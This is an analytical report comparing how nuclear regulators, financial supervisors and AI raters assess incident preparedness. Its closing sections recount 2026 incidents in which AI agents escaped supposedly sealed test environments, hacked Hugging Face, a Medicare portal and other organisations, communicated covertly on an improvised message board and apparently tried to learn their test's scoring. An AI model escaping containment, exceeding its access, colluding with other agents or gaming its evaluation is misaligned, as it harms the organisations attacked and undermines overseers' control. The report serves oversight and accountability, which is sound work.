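The NRC has tried to keep rehearsal and prompting from distorting the results of graded exercises. It checks new scenarios against old ones, penalises prompting and can order a repeat if, for instance, the participants had recently practised most of the scenario. Resident inspectors also watch an ordinary drill in the year between graded exercises.

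The NRC tells its inspectors not to choose a drill that the plant is staging for INPO, since people may not behave as they would in a real event. The same reasoning applies to the NRC's own graded exercise, which the plant also stages for an audience. The exercise shows what people can do when they have prepared for a known date. Because these conditions are favourable, a failure is very informative and a pass much less so.

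Exercises that simulate an armed attack are even less realistic. They need so many people that the plant may talk through some actions instead of performing them, or perform some out of order.

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan exposed a problem that more rehearsal of familiar accidents would not have solved. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power across the plant, and three reactors melted down. The disaster also wrecked roads and communications in the surrounding area, so responders had to deal with several failing reactors without much of the outside help that planners normally assume.

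The NRC rejected a petition from the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an anti-nuclear group, saying that most American plants already used "natural or destructive phenomena" in their exercise scenarios. NIRS then asked for examples involving tornadoes, tsunamis or ice storms that would block the roads. The request was fair, because the NRC's answer did not cover every plant and an exercise can begin with an earthquake but still assume that every road is open.

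Current exercises include accidents more severe than those that plants were designed to withstand. Inspectors check whether the control room supervisor switches to the procedures for these accidents when necessary, and whether the emergency centre can follow every reactor on the site at once. But the NRC wants scenarios to be "credible, logical, and challenging", and what people find credible depends on what they have already imagined. A tsunami as large as the one that hit Fukushima in 2011 would have seemed far-fetched to many planners a year earlier. For the same reason, an AI developer should probably get at least some of its scenarios from outsiders whose proposals it can't reject as unrealistic.

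### Fewer inspections, looser rules

In March 2026, the Commission approved a modified version of NRC staff proposals to reduce inspections (*Staff Requirements*, 2026). The staff had estimated that their proposals, together with earlier changes, would cut direct inspection hours by 38 per cent. The graded exercise stays on its two-year cycle, but three other emergency preparedness inspections, including the one for ordinary drills, move from every year to every two years.

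The staff's main argument is that plants have become safer. Since the process began, the yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60 per cent, and emergency reactor shutdowns have roughly halved. These figures measure how often things go wrong, so they are weak evidence of how well people respond when something does.

The staff argue that the yearly emergency preparedness inspections had not found significant problems. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because inspectors find fewer problems when they inspect less. For example, the staff's own data show that minor findings across all areas hit a low in 2020, which the staff attribute to the pandemic's effect on inspections. The Commission did order a broad assessment of the changes, and it allowed the staff to restore inspections if safety declines.

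Under an earlier NRC memo from January, also titled *Staff Requirements* (2026), a white finding that a plant identified itself no longer counts towards its level of oversight, although inspectors still follow it up. This extends the principle of the exercise critique, where a plant does better by finding a problem before the inspectors do. The change should encourage plants to look for problems, but it also means that a plant's overall rating may not reflect a problem that the NRC considers worth a white finding.

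Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the NRC will stop leading the mock attacks that test plants' security and will instead observe as the plants lead them.

The rules for emergency plans are also changing. Critics had long complained that they required plants to have certain procedures but didn't specify how well the response had to work. *Comments on NRC Proposed Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness* (2009), from the New York environmental group Riverkeeper, called for performance standards with a clear baseline that the NRC could enforce.

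In 2023, the NRC adopted a performance-based rule for small reactors and other new designs, as an alternative to requirements written mainly for large reactors. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) explains the reasoning. The rule requires plants to demonstrate an effective response in drills and exercises. On 1 July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed opening this approach to every type of reactor. The new rule would give Riverkeeper only half of what it asked for, because Riverkeeper also opposed flexibility in emergency planning, and flexibility is a large part of the rule's appeal to the industry.

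When a rule prescribes less, the exercise matters more, and so does how it is scored. NEI's draft *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023) would rate a plant by how many times it missed an objective during the previous eight quarters. One miss or none would be green, and two or more would be yellow. If each of the five failures in the invented example meant a missed objective, Plants A and B would both be yellow despite succeeding more than nine times out of ten.

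A plant can raise a percentage by adding easy drills, but it is harder to improve this count of misses that way. However, the count gives the plant a reason to practise as little as the rules allow, since every extra drill is another chance to miss. The draft sets a minimum of two attempts at each objective over the eight quarters, and a plant worried about its colour rating might well do no more than that.

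## Financial firms: control reports and simulated attacks

Banks usually check whether a supplier can handle a security incident by asking for an accountant's report on the supplier's controls. European regulators test important banks by requiring them to hire people to carry out a simulated attack, which most of the bank's staff learn about only afterwards. Both methods examine the ability to detect and respond to an incident, but they produce very different evidence.

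### What an accountant tests

The best-known control report for technology suppliers is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2). An accounting firm examines the company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type I report gives an opinion only on whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, typically three months to a year.

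One group of SOC 2 criteria covers noticing unusual events, deciding whether they are incidents, responding and recovering. The criterion on response, CC7.4, requires a company to execute "a defined incident response program" (Kirkpatrick, 2019, *SOC 2 Academy*). The AICPA's "points of focus", which guide the auditor, include assigning roles, containing the incident, restoring operations and evaluating how well the response worked (Cyberday, *CC7.4*).

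These topics are sensible, but companies have a lot of freedom in how they address them. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) requires controls to give "reasonable assurance" that the company will achieve its own objectives. A company that promises to contain incidents within an hour and one that promises only to act promptly could both satisfy CC7.4.

Auditors can't read every record, so they take samples. They commonly check 25 to 60 cases of a control that staff perform many times a day, and the single case of a yearly control. Suppose a company received 400 security alerts last year and its staff mishandled 20 of them. An auditor who picks 25 alerts at random has slightly more than a one-in-four chance of seeing none of the 20. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that staff usually handle alerts properly, but much weaker evidence that they will properly handle a particular serious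 alert.

If the company had no serious incident during the period, the auditor has no response to sample. A careful auditor says so in the detailed results, but a customer who reads only the opinion at the front will miss it.

The opinion also covers only the system the company chose to describe, and the company can exclude controls run by its suppliers. An AI developer's report might cover the service it sells to customers but leave out the computers it uses to train and test unreleased models. The auditor can give a clean opinion even after finding failures in the described system, if it considers them too minor to change the opinion, and the detailed results may list several of these.

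A routine check of controls can reveal little about how a company will respond to an attack. In September 2013, the American retailer Target was certified as meeting the payment card industry's security standard, which is separate from SOC 2 but also relies on periodic checks of controls. Within about three months, intruders had stolen some 40 million card numbers. According to a 2014 staff report for the US Senate Commerce Committee, Target's detection software had raised alerts about the intruders' programs, but its security team did not act on them. An assessor could have confirmed that Target had the right software and people monitoring it without learning how they would respond to a real alert.

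In a set of slides, Sinn (2022), who works on security testing at Germany's central bank, similarly notes that a bank may have a written process for escalating alerts, but a test may reveal that somebody did not pass an alert on.

### A secret attack on live systems

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing (TLPT), in which testers imitate the attackers a particular firm is most likely to face. Article 26, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (European Union, 2022), requires these tests at least every three years on the live systems that support a firm's critical or important functions, although regulators can change the frequency.

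The method comes from the TIBER-EU framework (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming). The Netherlands had been running such tests since 2016, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), and the European Central Bank (ECB) published a version for the whole EU in 2018. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed legal rules, which cover the largest banks, clearing houses and securities depositories, as well as payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the two previous years, unless the authority decides that a test isn't justified.

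| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The firm appoints a small team to run the test, chooses which functions to include and hires outside specialists | Up to 6 months from notification to submit the scope |
| Threat intelligence | Specialists study who might attack the firm, and the firm selects at least three scenarios | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Attack | Testers carry out the scenarios | At least 12 weeks |
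| Reports and replay | The defenders learn about the test, both sides write reports, and they go through the attack together | Up to 10 weeks |
| Summary and repair plan | The firm tells the authority what the test found and how it will fix the problems | Up to 8 weeks after the authority accepts both reports |

A firm that spent the minimum time on the attack and used every other period in full would finish about 14 months after notification, not counting the time the authority takes for its approvals. The attack also lasts longer than a nuclear exercise, where staff know the date and have to perform well on one day. Defenders in a simulated attack have to notice something wrong during an ordinary week, possibly at night, while busy with other work.

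Only the team running the test, the firm's top management, the outside specialists and the authority may know about it, and they use a code name wherever possible. The Commission explains that security staff who knew about a test would be more alert than usual. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which applies to the large banks the ECB supervises directly, a breach of secrecy can invalidate the test.

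If the defenders notice the attack, the team running the test can propose a way to continue in secret, which the authority must approve. That team can also help testers who get stuck, for instance by giving them access they failed to obtain themselves. This is a reasonable use of expensive testers, since a firm with a strong outer defence still needs to know what would happen if somebody got past it. However, a count of successful attacks that includes assisted ones overstates how far a real attacker would have got, so readers also need to know how much help the testers received.

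Secrecy also makes part of the response hard to test. *Building cyber resilience in practice*, from Luxembourg's bankers' association (ABBL), describes the tests as covering escalation, decision-making and crisis management as well as technical controls. But if the defenders start to escalate the incident, the team running the test must contain this where necessary. The ECB wants senior people on that team partly so that they can stop colleagues from alerting the authorities unnecessarily. A bank may therefore learn that its staff were about to call the regulator, but not whether the call would have reached the right person or what the regulator would have done. An AI developer would need a separate, open exercise to test its contacts with government and its computing suppliers.

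### Who chooses the testers and who sees the results

The firm selects and pays its own testers, which creates a conflict of interest. To address this, the rules require the firm to send the authority evidence that the testers meet the legal criteria before signing a contract. The firm can't hire them if the authority considers that they don't.

The European Commission sets detailed criteria for outside testers, who must provide at least five references from earlier work and carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. Their team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. In exceptional cases, a financial firm may hire testers who don't meet these criteria if it takes measures to address the added risk. The criteria would be hard to copy directly for AI incidents, because few people could have five years' experience of testing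 responses to such incidents.

Large banks under the ECB's direct supervision must always use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff with the authority's approval, but must use outside testers for every third test. The specialists who study the threats must always come from outside the firm.

The authority follows the test throughout and gets weekly progress reports during the attack. Afterwards it gets reports from the testers and the defenders, then a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs. For each problem, the plan must give its cause, the proposed fix, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing. An after-action report should contain the same information, but here an outside party ran the attack and the authority gets a copy.

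Under the guidance in the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025), the defenders' report lists the testers' actions that the defenders detected, with log entries and a timeline comparing both sides' actions. The report is especially useful because an assessor could use it to work out how many steps the defenders noticed and how long they took to respond. A SOC 2 auditor who samples old alerts can't do this, because nobody knows which attacks produced no alert.

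At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the firm carried out the test according to the rules. The attestation must list the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack and the documents that the authority examined, but it need not report how well the defenders did. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) states that a test does not end in a "pass or fail". A bank can therefore receive an attestation even if its defenders missed every attack.

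There are good reasons for this, since a bank that could fail would want easy scenarios and would have less reason to help testers who got stuck. The Commission also strongly encourages authorities not to let the officials overseeing a test supervise the same firm while it lasts. The findings still reach the supervisors, who assess the repair plan, but customers don't see them. *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Format* (2026), a template from the Dutch central bank (DNB), allows the firm to share its summary with relevant people inside the firm, the authority, and the official test teams of other countries that took part. An outsider can learn from a bank's attestation that it went through a demanding test, but almost nothing about the result.

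### What the tests have found

The UK has a similar scheme, CBEST, and its regulators publish combined findings without naming firms. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments, in which testers used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. The Bank doesn't report how many tactics failed, so the success rate can't be calculated.

Several of the weaknesses concerned detection. Firms with badly tuned monitoring were less able to spot an attack early. Some did not inspect network traffic well enough to distinguish an attacker from normal activity. Others had trouble detecting that data was leaving their systems, a weakness that is particularly relevant to the theft of model weights.

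The firms had also rated their own use of threat intelligence, meaning information about likely attackers. Their scores exceeded the targets in every area and were highest for day-to-day operations. The Bank saw this as a sign of "well-established processes for detecting and analysing threat activity", in the same publication that described testers exploiting weak detection. The self-assessment covered a narrower subject than the simulated attack did, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But someone who had seen only the firms' own scores would have greatly overestimated their ability to detect an attack.

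The previous year's findings were similar. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) reported gaps in firms' basic defences and named detection and incident response among the areas needing attention. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* noted that such gaps persist even in some of the world's most heavily regulated institutions. The repeated findings suggest that years of routine audits had not removed fairly ordinary problems. They don't prove that individual firms ignored their results, because the group tested may change from year to year.

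The 2025 findings do not include how many firms detected the testers or how long those firms took to do so. Regulators could publish both figures for the group without identifying any firm, and they would show more about preparedness than the number of successful tactics does.

The Bank also wants firms to check that completed repairs work. It encourages firms to change testers between assessments, and regulators will ask a firm to explain why it kept the same one. A new tester brings different methods and has less reason to protect the firm.

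### Measuring recovery

Finance also has numerical targets for recovery after a failure. A recovery time objective is the longest a system should be out of action. A recovery point objective is the maximum amount of recent data, measured in time, that a firm is prepared to lose. The UK adds impact tolerance, the maximum disruption to an important service that a firm can allow before the harm to customers or the financial system becomes intolerable.

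Suppose a bank's payment system fails at 10:00. The bank has a recovery time objective of two hours, a recovery point objective of 15 minutes and an impact tolerance of 24 hours for its payment service. Staff restore the system at 13:00, using data saved at 9:50.

| Target | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | Working again by 12:00 | Missed by one hour |
| Recovery point | No data lost from before 9:45 | Met, with ten minutes of data lost |
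| Impact tolerance | Customers can make payments again by 10:00 the next day | Met, with 21 hours to spare |

These limits are invented, but two hours is a real benchmark. Under international principles published in 2012, payment systems, clearing houses and similar institutions should plan to have their critical computer systems running again within two hours of a disruption.

The main difference is that recovery targets apply to systems and data, while an impact tolerance applies to a service that people use. If the bank's computers had stayed down for two days but staff had processed urgent payments by other means, the bank would have missed its recovery time target badly but might still have stayed within its tolerance. UK regulators require firms to set their own tolerances and, since March 2025, to be able to stay within them in severe but plausible scenarios.

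A disruption short enough for one bank to tolerate may still be too long for everyone else. After a 2024 cyber stress test, the Bank of England told important firms to consider its Financial Policy Committee's separate tolerance for disruption to payments and settlement, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025). The Bank also warned that customers may not be able to move large, specialised payments to another provider.

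A recovery time objective could reward an AI developer for the wrong decision. In the antiviral case, the night team was right to shut down the service and the company was right not to restore it, but this would have counted as a failure under a target that measured only how quickly the model came back. Impact tolerance is more useful because, like the hospitals' 96-hour plan, it requires the developer to work out in advance how long essential customers could manage without the service.

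### Certificates held by AI developers

The largest AI developers have obtained the security reports and certifications that business customers usually expect. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both advertised SOC 2 Type II reports and certification under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Google held both for its cloud business, through which it sells access to its Gemini models. The companies list these reports and certifications publicly but generally share the full SOC 2 report only with customers and others who agree to keep it confidential.

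A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is specific to AI. Published in 2023, it sets requirements for how an organisation manages the AI systems it develops or uses. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that the audit firm Schellman had certified it to the standard. Schellman is accredited by ANAB, which means ANAB had checked its competence. Google's cloud business has also obtained this certificate.

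ISO/IEC 27001 is directly relevant to stolen model weights. Its controls cover planning for security incidents, judging which events count as incidents, responding, learning from them and preserving evidence. An agent breaking into another company's systems would probably count as a security incident too. But the standard protects the developer's information, so a developer may never use its procedures when a customer misuses a working model or when researchers find a dangerous capability in a released one.

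ISO/IEC 42001 partly fills this gap. It requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society, and its list of controls includes a way for outsiders to report harmful effects and a plan for telling users about incidents. However, it mainly covers management processes. It sets no time limit for restricting a dangerous model and does not require staff to practise regaining control of one. A developer could have a well-run process for assessing risks and informing users without ever having tested its emergency shutdown.

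OpenAI and Anthropic had published certificates before the incidents they disclosed in the summer of 2026. Neither SOC 2 nor the ISO standards required auditors to test whether staff could stop an AI agent that had exceeded its authority, so the incidents don't mean that the auditors did their work badly.

Threat-led testing could cover more of these situations. The ECB describes its framework as suitable for any sector, and an attempted theft of model weights would fit it well, because the testers could play the thief and record when the developer noticed. Incidents without an attacker fit less easily, since the scenarios normally start from a real group or type of attacker. However, the EU's rules let a firm base one scenario on a future and possibly fictional threat, and an AI developer could use that scenario to simulate a misbehaving agent.

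## Rating AI developers' containment plans from published documents

The easiest way to assess an AI developer is to read what it has published. This doesn't need the company's consent or a new law, and anyone can check the result against the same documents. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that focuses on safety practices at frontier AI developers, rated five companies using only material that was public by 18 August. It scored each company from 0 to 5 on six practices, one of which was having a containment plan.

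| Company | Containment plan (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 |
| Google | 2 |
| xAI | 1 |
| Anthropic | 0 |
| Meta | 0 |

The average is 1.2, and no company scored above 3. Anthropic scored zero because it had not published a plan, which readers can check by looking for one. Careful readers might disagree, however, about whether Google deserved a 2 or a 3.

Guidelight's scores also cover only companies' published plans, not how they handled real incidents. OpenAI got the highest score, a 3, about a month after its agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents from Anthropic, which scored zero, also reached outside systems. These incidents don't make the ratings wrong, but a customer would be wrong to take OpenAI's 3 to mean that it was good at containing its models.

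The cut-off date matters for the same reason. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, eight days after the cut-off. Any rating needs a cut-off, but this one excluded one of the more useful documents about the company's ability to respond.

### What a reader can learn from a plan

An assessor can learn a good deal about a plan's design effectiveness from the published text, starting with the trigger for action. The assessor can check a measurable trigger on paper, such as the 3 per cent limit in the antiviral case, but not a promise to act when a risk becomes "severe".

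Containment plans often seem to have vague triggers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the documents in which AI companies explain how they will manage the gravest risks from their models. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no measurable condition. Without written criteria like those at nuclear plants, an assessor could judge only whether staff had been sincere.

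A reader can also check which models the plan covers. Developers run some models that customers never see, so customers can't notice when those models misbehave. In the Anthropic incident, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026), a mistake in setting up an outside safety evaluation gave the agents an unintended path to the internet. A plan that covered only the models on sale would not have applied to that incident.

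SecureWorld, a cybersecurity publication, suggests that businesses buying AI services ask whether the developer has a published plan for agents that exceed their permissions, who investigates when containment fails, and whether the developer promises to disclose a breach that didn't affect the customer. The question about investigation is particularly useful because a plan can explain in detail how to shut a model down but leave the developer as the only judge of what happened. SecureWorld also suggests asking whether the developer has tested its plan. A plan can include a rehearsal schedule, but a reader needs an after-action report or some other record to find out whether staff followed it.

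The plan should also name the role that can order a shutdown. Publishing this takes one sentence and reveals almost nothing to an attacker. Assessors can easily check it later by asking whoever is on duty.

### How an average hides a missing plan

Guidelight's overall grade is the average of a company's six scores. Anthropic scored 3 on every practice except the containment plan:

**(3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 0) ÷ 6 = 2.50**

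OpenAI's average was also 2.50, so its six scores add up to 15. Its containment plan scored 3, which means its other five practices averaged 2.4. Anthropic scored higher on those five practices taken together and much lower on containment, but the two companies got the same grade.

Averaging also lets a company offset a missing plan with higher scores on other practices. Anthropic's grade would rise to 3.00 if it published a plan that earned a 3, but also if it published no plan and raised three of its other scores from 3 to 4. A company with no plan and perfect scores on the other five practices would average about 4.2 out of 5, well above both OpenAI's and Anthropic's grades.

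This may be acceptable if the grade is meant to summarise a company's general attitude to safety. It is misleading as a guide to preparedness, because the company's good work in other areas does not help a night team that needs to shut down a model. The nuclear indicator hid the weakness of the hypothetical Plant B in the same way.

The simplest remedy is to print the lowest score next to the average. Anthropic's entry would then show an average of 2.50 and a lowest score of 0. An assessor could also set a minimum score for essential practices and withhold a good overall grade from any company that falls below it. Both methods require someone to decide which practices are essential, and companies will dispute those decisions. But using an average involves the same kind of decision, made less openly, because it treats all six practices as equally important.

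### Other ratings of the same companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their safety work as a whole, ranks them in a very different order. Seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. Meta came fourth, and xAI came seventh with one of the three failing grades.

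| Company | Containment plan (Guidelight) | Overall safety (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | C |
| Google | 2 | C |
| xAI | 1 | Fail |
| Anthropic | 0 | C+ |
| Meta | 0 | 4th of 9 |

The company with the best overall grade scored zero for its containment plan, while a company that failed overall scored one point. The two ratings measure different things. The index uses US grade points, so the gap between a C+ and a C is 0.3 on a scale up to 4.3. If all 37 indicators counted equally, each would contribute less than 3 per cent of the result. Even a complete failure on an indicator about emergency plans would barely change the overall grade, so the individual findings are more useful for judging incident response.

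The index has one advantage over Guidelight's method. It surveys companies, so they can describe arrangements they have not published. However, only five of the nine companies responded, and their answers are still their own accounts, like the British banks' generous ratings of themselves. Only an assessor with access could check a company's claim to have an unpublished plan.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* comes closer to Guidelight's subject. It found measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", with companies typically describing open research questions instead of actions they would take. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified risks. A company whose plan covers only the dangers it has already listed may be slow to realise that the plan applies to a new one.

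These findings are consistent with Guidelight's low scores, but they are not entirely independent evidence because both assessments relied on what companies had chosen to publish. If several developers had detailed but unpublished containment plans, both assessments would have missed them.

### No plan or an unpublished plan

The zeros for Anthropic and Meta could therefore mean that they have no containment plans, or that they have good ones they keep private. SecureWorld treats these possibilities as nearly the same when it goes from Guidelight's finding that few leading developers have published a plan to the claim that the industry's approach is "largely undocumented". The finding supports only the weaker claim that the approach is largely unpublished.

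A company with a plan might have sensible reasons, including legal ones, to keep it private. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise to consumers as a deceptive practice, and it has brought cases against companies that did not follow their own privacy policies. A developer's lawyers could reasonably worry that if the company publicly promised to shut down a misbehaving model within an hour and staff took three, the promise might be used against it in court. Publishing a vague plan carries less legal risk, and publishing no plan carries even less. This concern is weaker where the law already requires developers to publish how they will respond to serious incidents.

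Security is another reason not to publish a containment plan in full. An intruder who knew exactly which signs would trigger a shutdown could try to avoid them. AI models also learn from public text, so a published plan might end up in the training data of the model it was meant to contain.

These are good reasons to withhold some details, but not to publish nothing. A developer could publish who has authority to order a shutdown, whom it will notify, how often it rehearses and who will investigate afterwards, while keeping the exact triggers and technical steps private. The nuclear regulator makes a similar compromise when it keeps an exercise's scenario secret beforehand but not the exercise itself.

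Nobody outside a company can evaluate a fully secret plan, so a company that says its plan is confidential gives the public no more to judge than one that doesn't answer. Guidelight was right to give no credit for plans that might exist, because otherwise a developer with no plan could have received the same score as one that had published its plan and accepted the legal risk.

This method rewards good writing more than readiness. Suppose one developer publishes a thorough plan that its staff have never rehearsed, while a rival rehearses every three months and publishes nothing. A rating based on public documents would put the first developer well ahead, even though most people would rather have the second handle a real emergency. The first developer could also raise its score in a week by hiring a good writer, and companies that care about their ratings will probably make easy improvements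 like that first.

Confidential access could show whether a developer has an unpublished plan. Large customers are well placed to ask for the plan on the same confidential terms as a SOC 2 report. This would help them decide whether to buy, but it would do little for everyone else an incident might affect. For them, an assessor would have to read the plan and publish a judgement of its quality, which is more than the European attestations for banks offer.

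Outsiders can hold a company to a published plan more easily than to a confidential one. If a developer has promised to notify the authorities within a day, journalists, customers and its own employees can compare the promise with what it did. They can also notice if the company quietly drops the promise. This could happen, since the Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful, as Axios reported. Assessors should therefore keep dated copies of public plans, so that they can tell if a company rewrites its plan after an incident to match what its staff did.

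## What the 2026 incidents showed about response at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems, although nobody had told them to. The incidents tested both companies' preparedness without warning. Many of the dates are now public, including when an incident started, when the developer noticed it and when it worked out that its own agents were responsible (attribution). In some cases, the public dates also include when the developer contained the agents and when it told the victim and the public. The gaps between these dates measure how quickly the developer responded.

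### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off and in an environment meant to keep the agents off the open internet. Some agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

| Date (times in UTC) | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face | Start |
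| 13 July | The attack ends | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it | |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data | |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity in its own systems | Detection |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests | Containment begins |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face | Attribution and notification |
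| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Disclosure |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the main model family | Containment continues |

The alert came 8 days and 7 hours after the agents first obtained Hugging Face's data, and about six days after the attack ended. OpenAI staff began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert, even though it arrived at 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco.

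OpenAI was also lucky to get the alert, which the monitoring tool raised when the agents started breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Nobody connected it with Hugging Face at first. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. It had already cancelled two of them while investigating the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

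California, which sued OpenAI in November, describes the discovery differently. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. By OpenAI's own account, staff were already stopping the tests a day earlier, but the company still needed Hugging Face's help to confirm where its agents had been.

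An assessor who asks only for "time to containment" could get any of three answers from OpenAI, depending on what counts as contained. OpenAI began stopping the tests within six hours, but it did not stop all training and use of the main model until 25 July, and it shut down the last related version ten days after the alert.

### Missed warnings

OpenAI could have acted earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) pointed out. Around 26 May, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents.

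On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using a shared server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents' traffic then brought the server down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, preserved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server with the known weakness fixed. On 6 July, OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw.

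Taken alone, this was a competent response. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

Nuclear inspectors would judge the 27 June decision by what the staff knew and by the staff's written criteria. The staff were watching a hacking test, in which agents are supposed to hack. OpenAI may not have had suitable criteria, because in late August it was still developing severity triggers for agents that coordinate without permission. If so, the plan was more at fault than the people on call.

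The delay before public disclosure also depends on the starting point. OpenAI told the public ten days after the attack began, but about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents doing things they shouldn't.

### Medicare and Anthropic

Another incident took much longer to become known. OpenAI's agents reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. These dates are less well documented than those for Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* supports only the month of the access, reporting California's allegation that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

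OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on which day in August it learned of the access. Ten days might be reasonable if staff needed time to confirm what had happened. Any legal reporting deadline that runs from discovery would also depend on that date.

OpenAI's revelations prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had ever escaped unnoticed, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78*. Anthropic found that several had hacked into three organisations from supposedly sealed-off environments, with the earliest incident in April. It disclosed this on 30 July.

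| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's earliest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| From first access until the developer knew | 9 days | 44 to 74 days | At least 82 days |
| From then until it told the victim or the public | Same day | 10 to 40 days | At most 9 days |
| Total | 9 days | 84 days | 91 to 120 days |

The Anthropic figures assume that its review began after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July.

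Anthropic looks worst in the first row, which suggests that its monitoring at the time was poor. But the interval is known only because the company reviewed old tests. A developer that had never looked would have no incidents to report and might appear to have a perfect record. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also found its systems hacking into places they shouldn't. An assessor should therefore be suspicious of a developer that reports no such incidents unless it can show how it searched for them.

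### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the Hugging Face incident while its own investigation was still under way. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

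They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, and they had to ask OpenAI for any further data because they could not search its systems themselves.

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limitations of this set, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search. They then took 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

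Any assessor who depends on a company for data could use this kind of check. If OpenAI had left out an important group of agents, some messages would have had no identifiable author. OpenAI also supplied the messages, so the check isn't perfect, but to defeat it a company would have to remove the same agents from both sets of records.

Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made some serious mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators spot-checked the work but expect they missed other errors. They also could not rule out that the model had lied to them. Using another company's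 model would reduce that risk, but a developer may not want to send its transcripts to a competitor.

The main finding was that roughly 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other communicated on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored them. This differs from the Center for AI Safety's earlier account, in which the models were trying to steal the answers.

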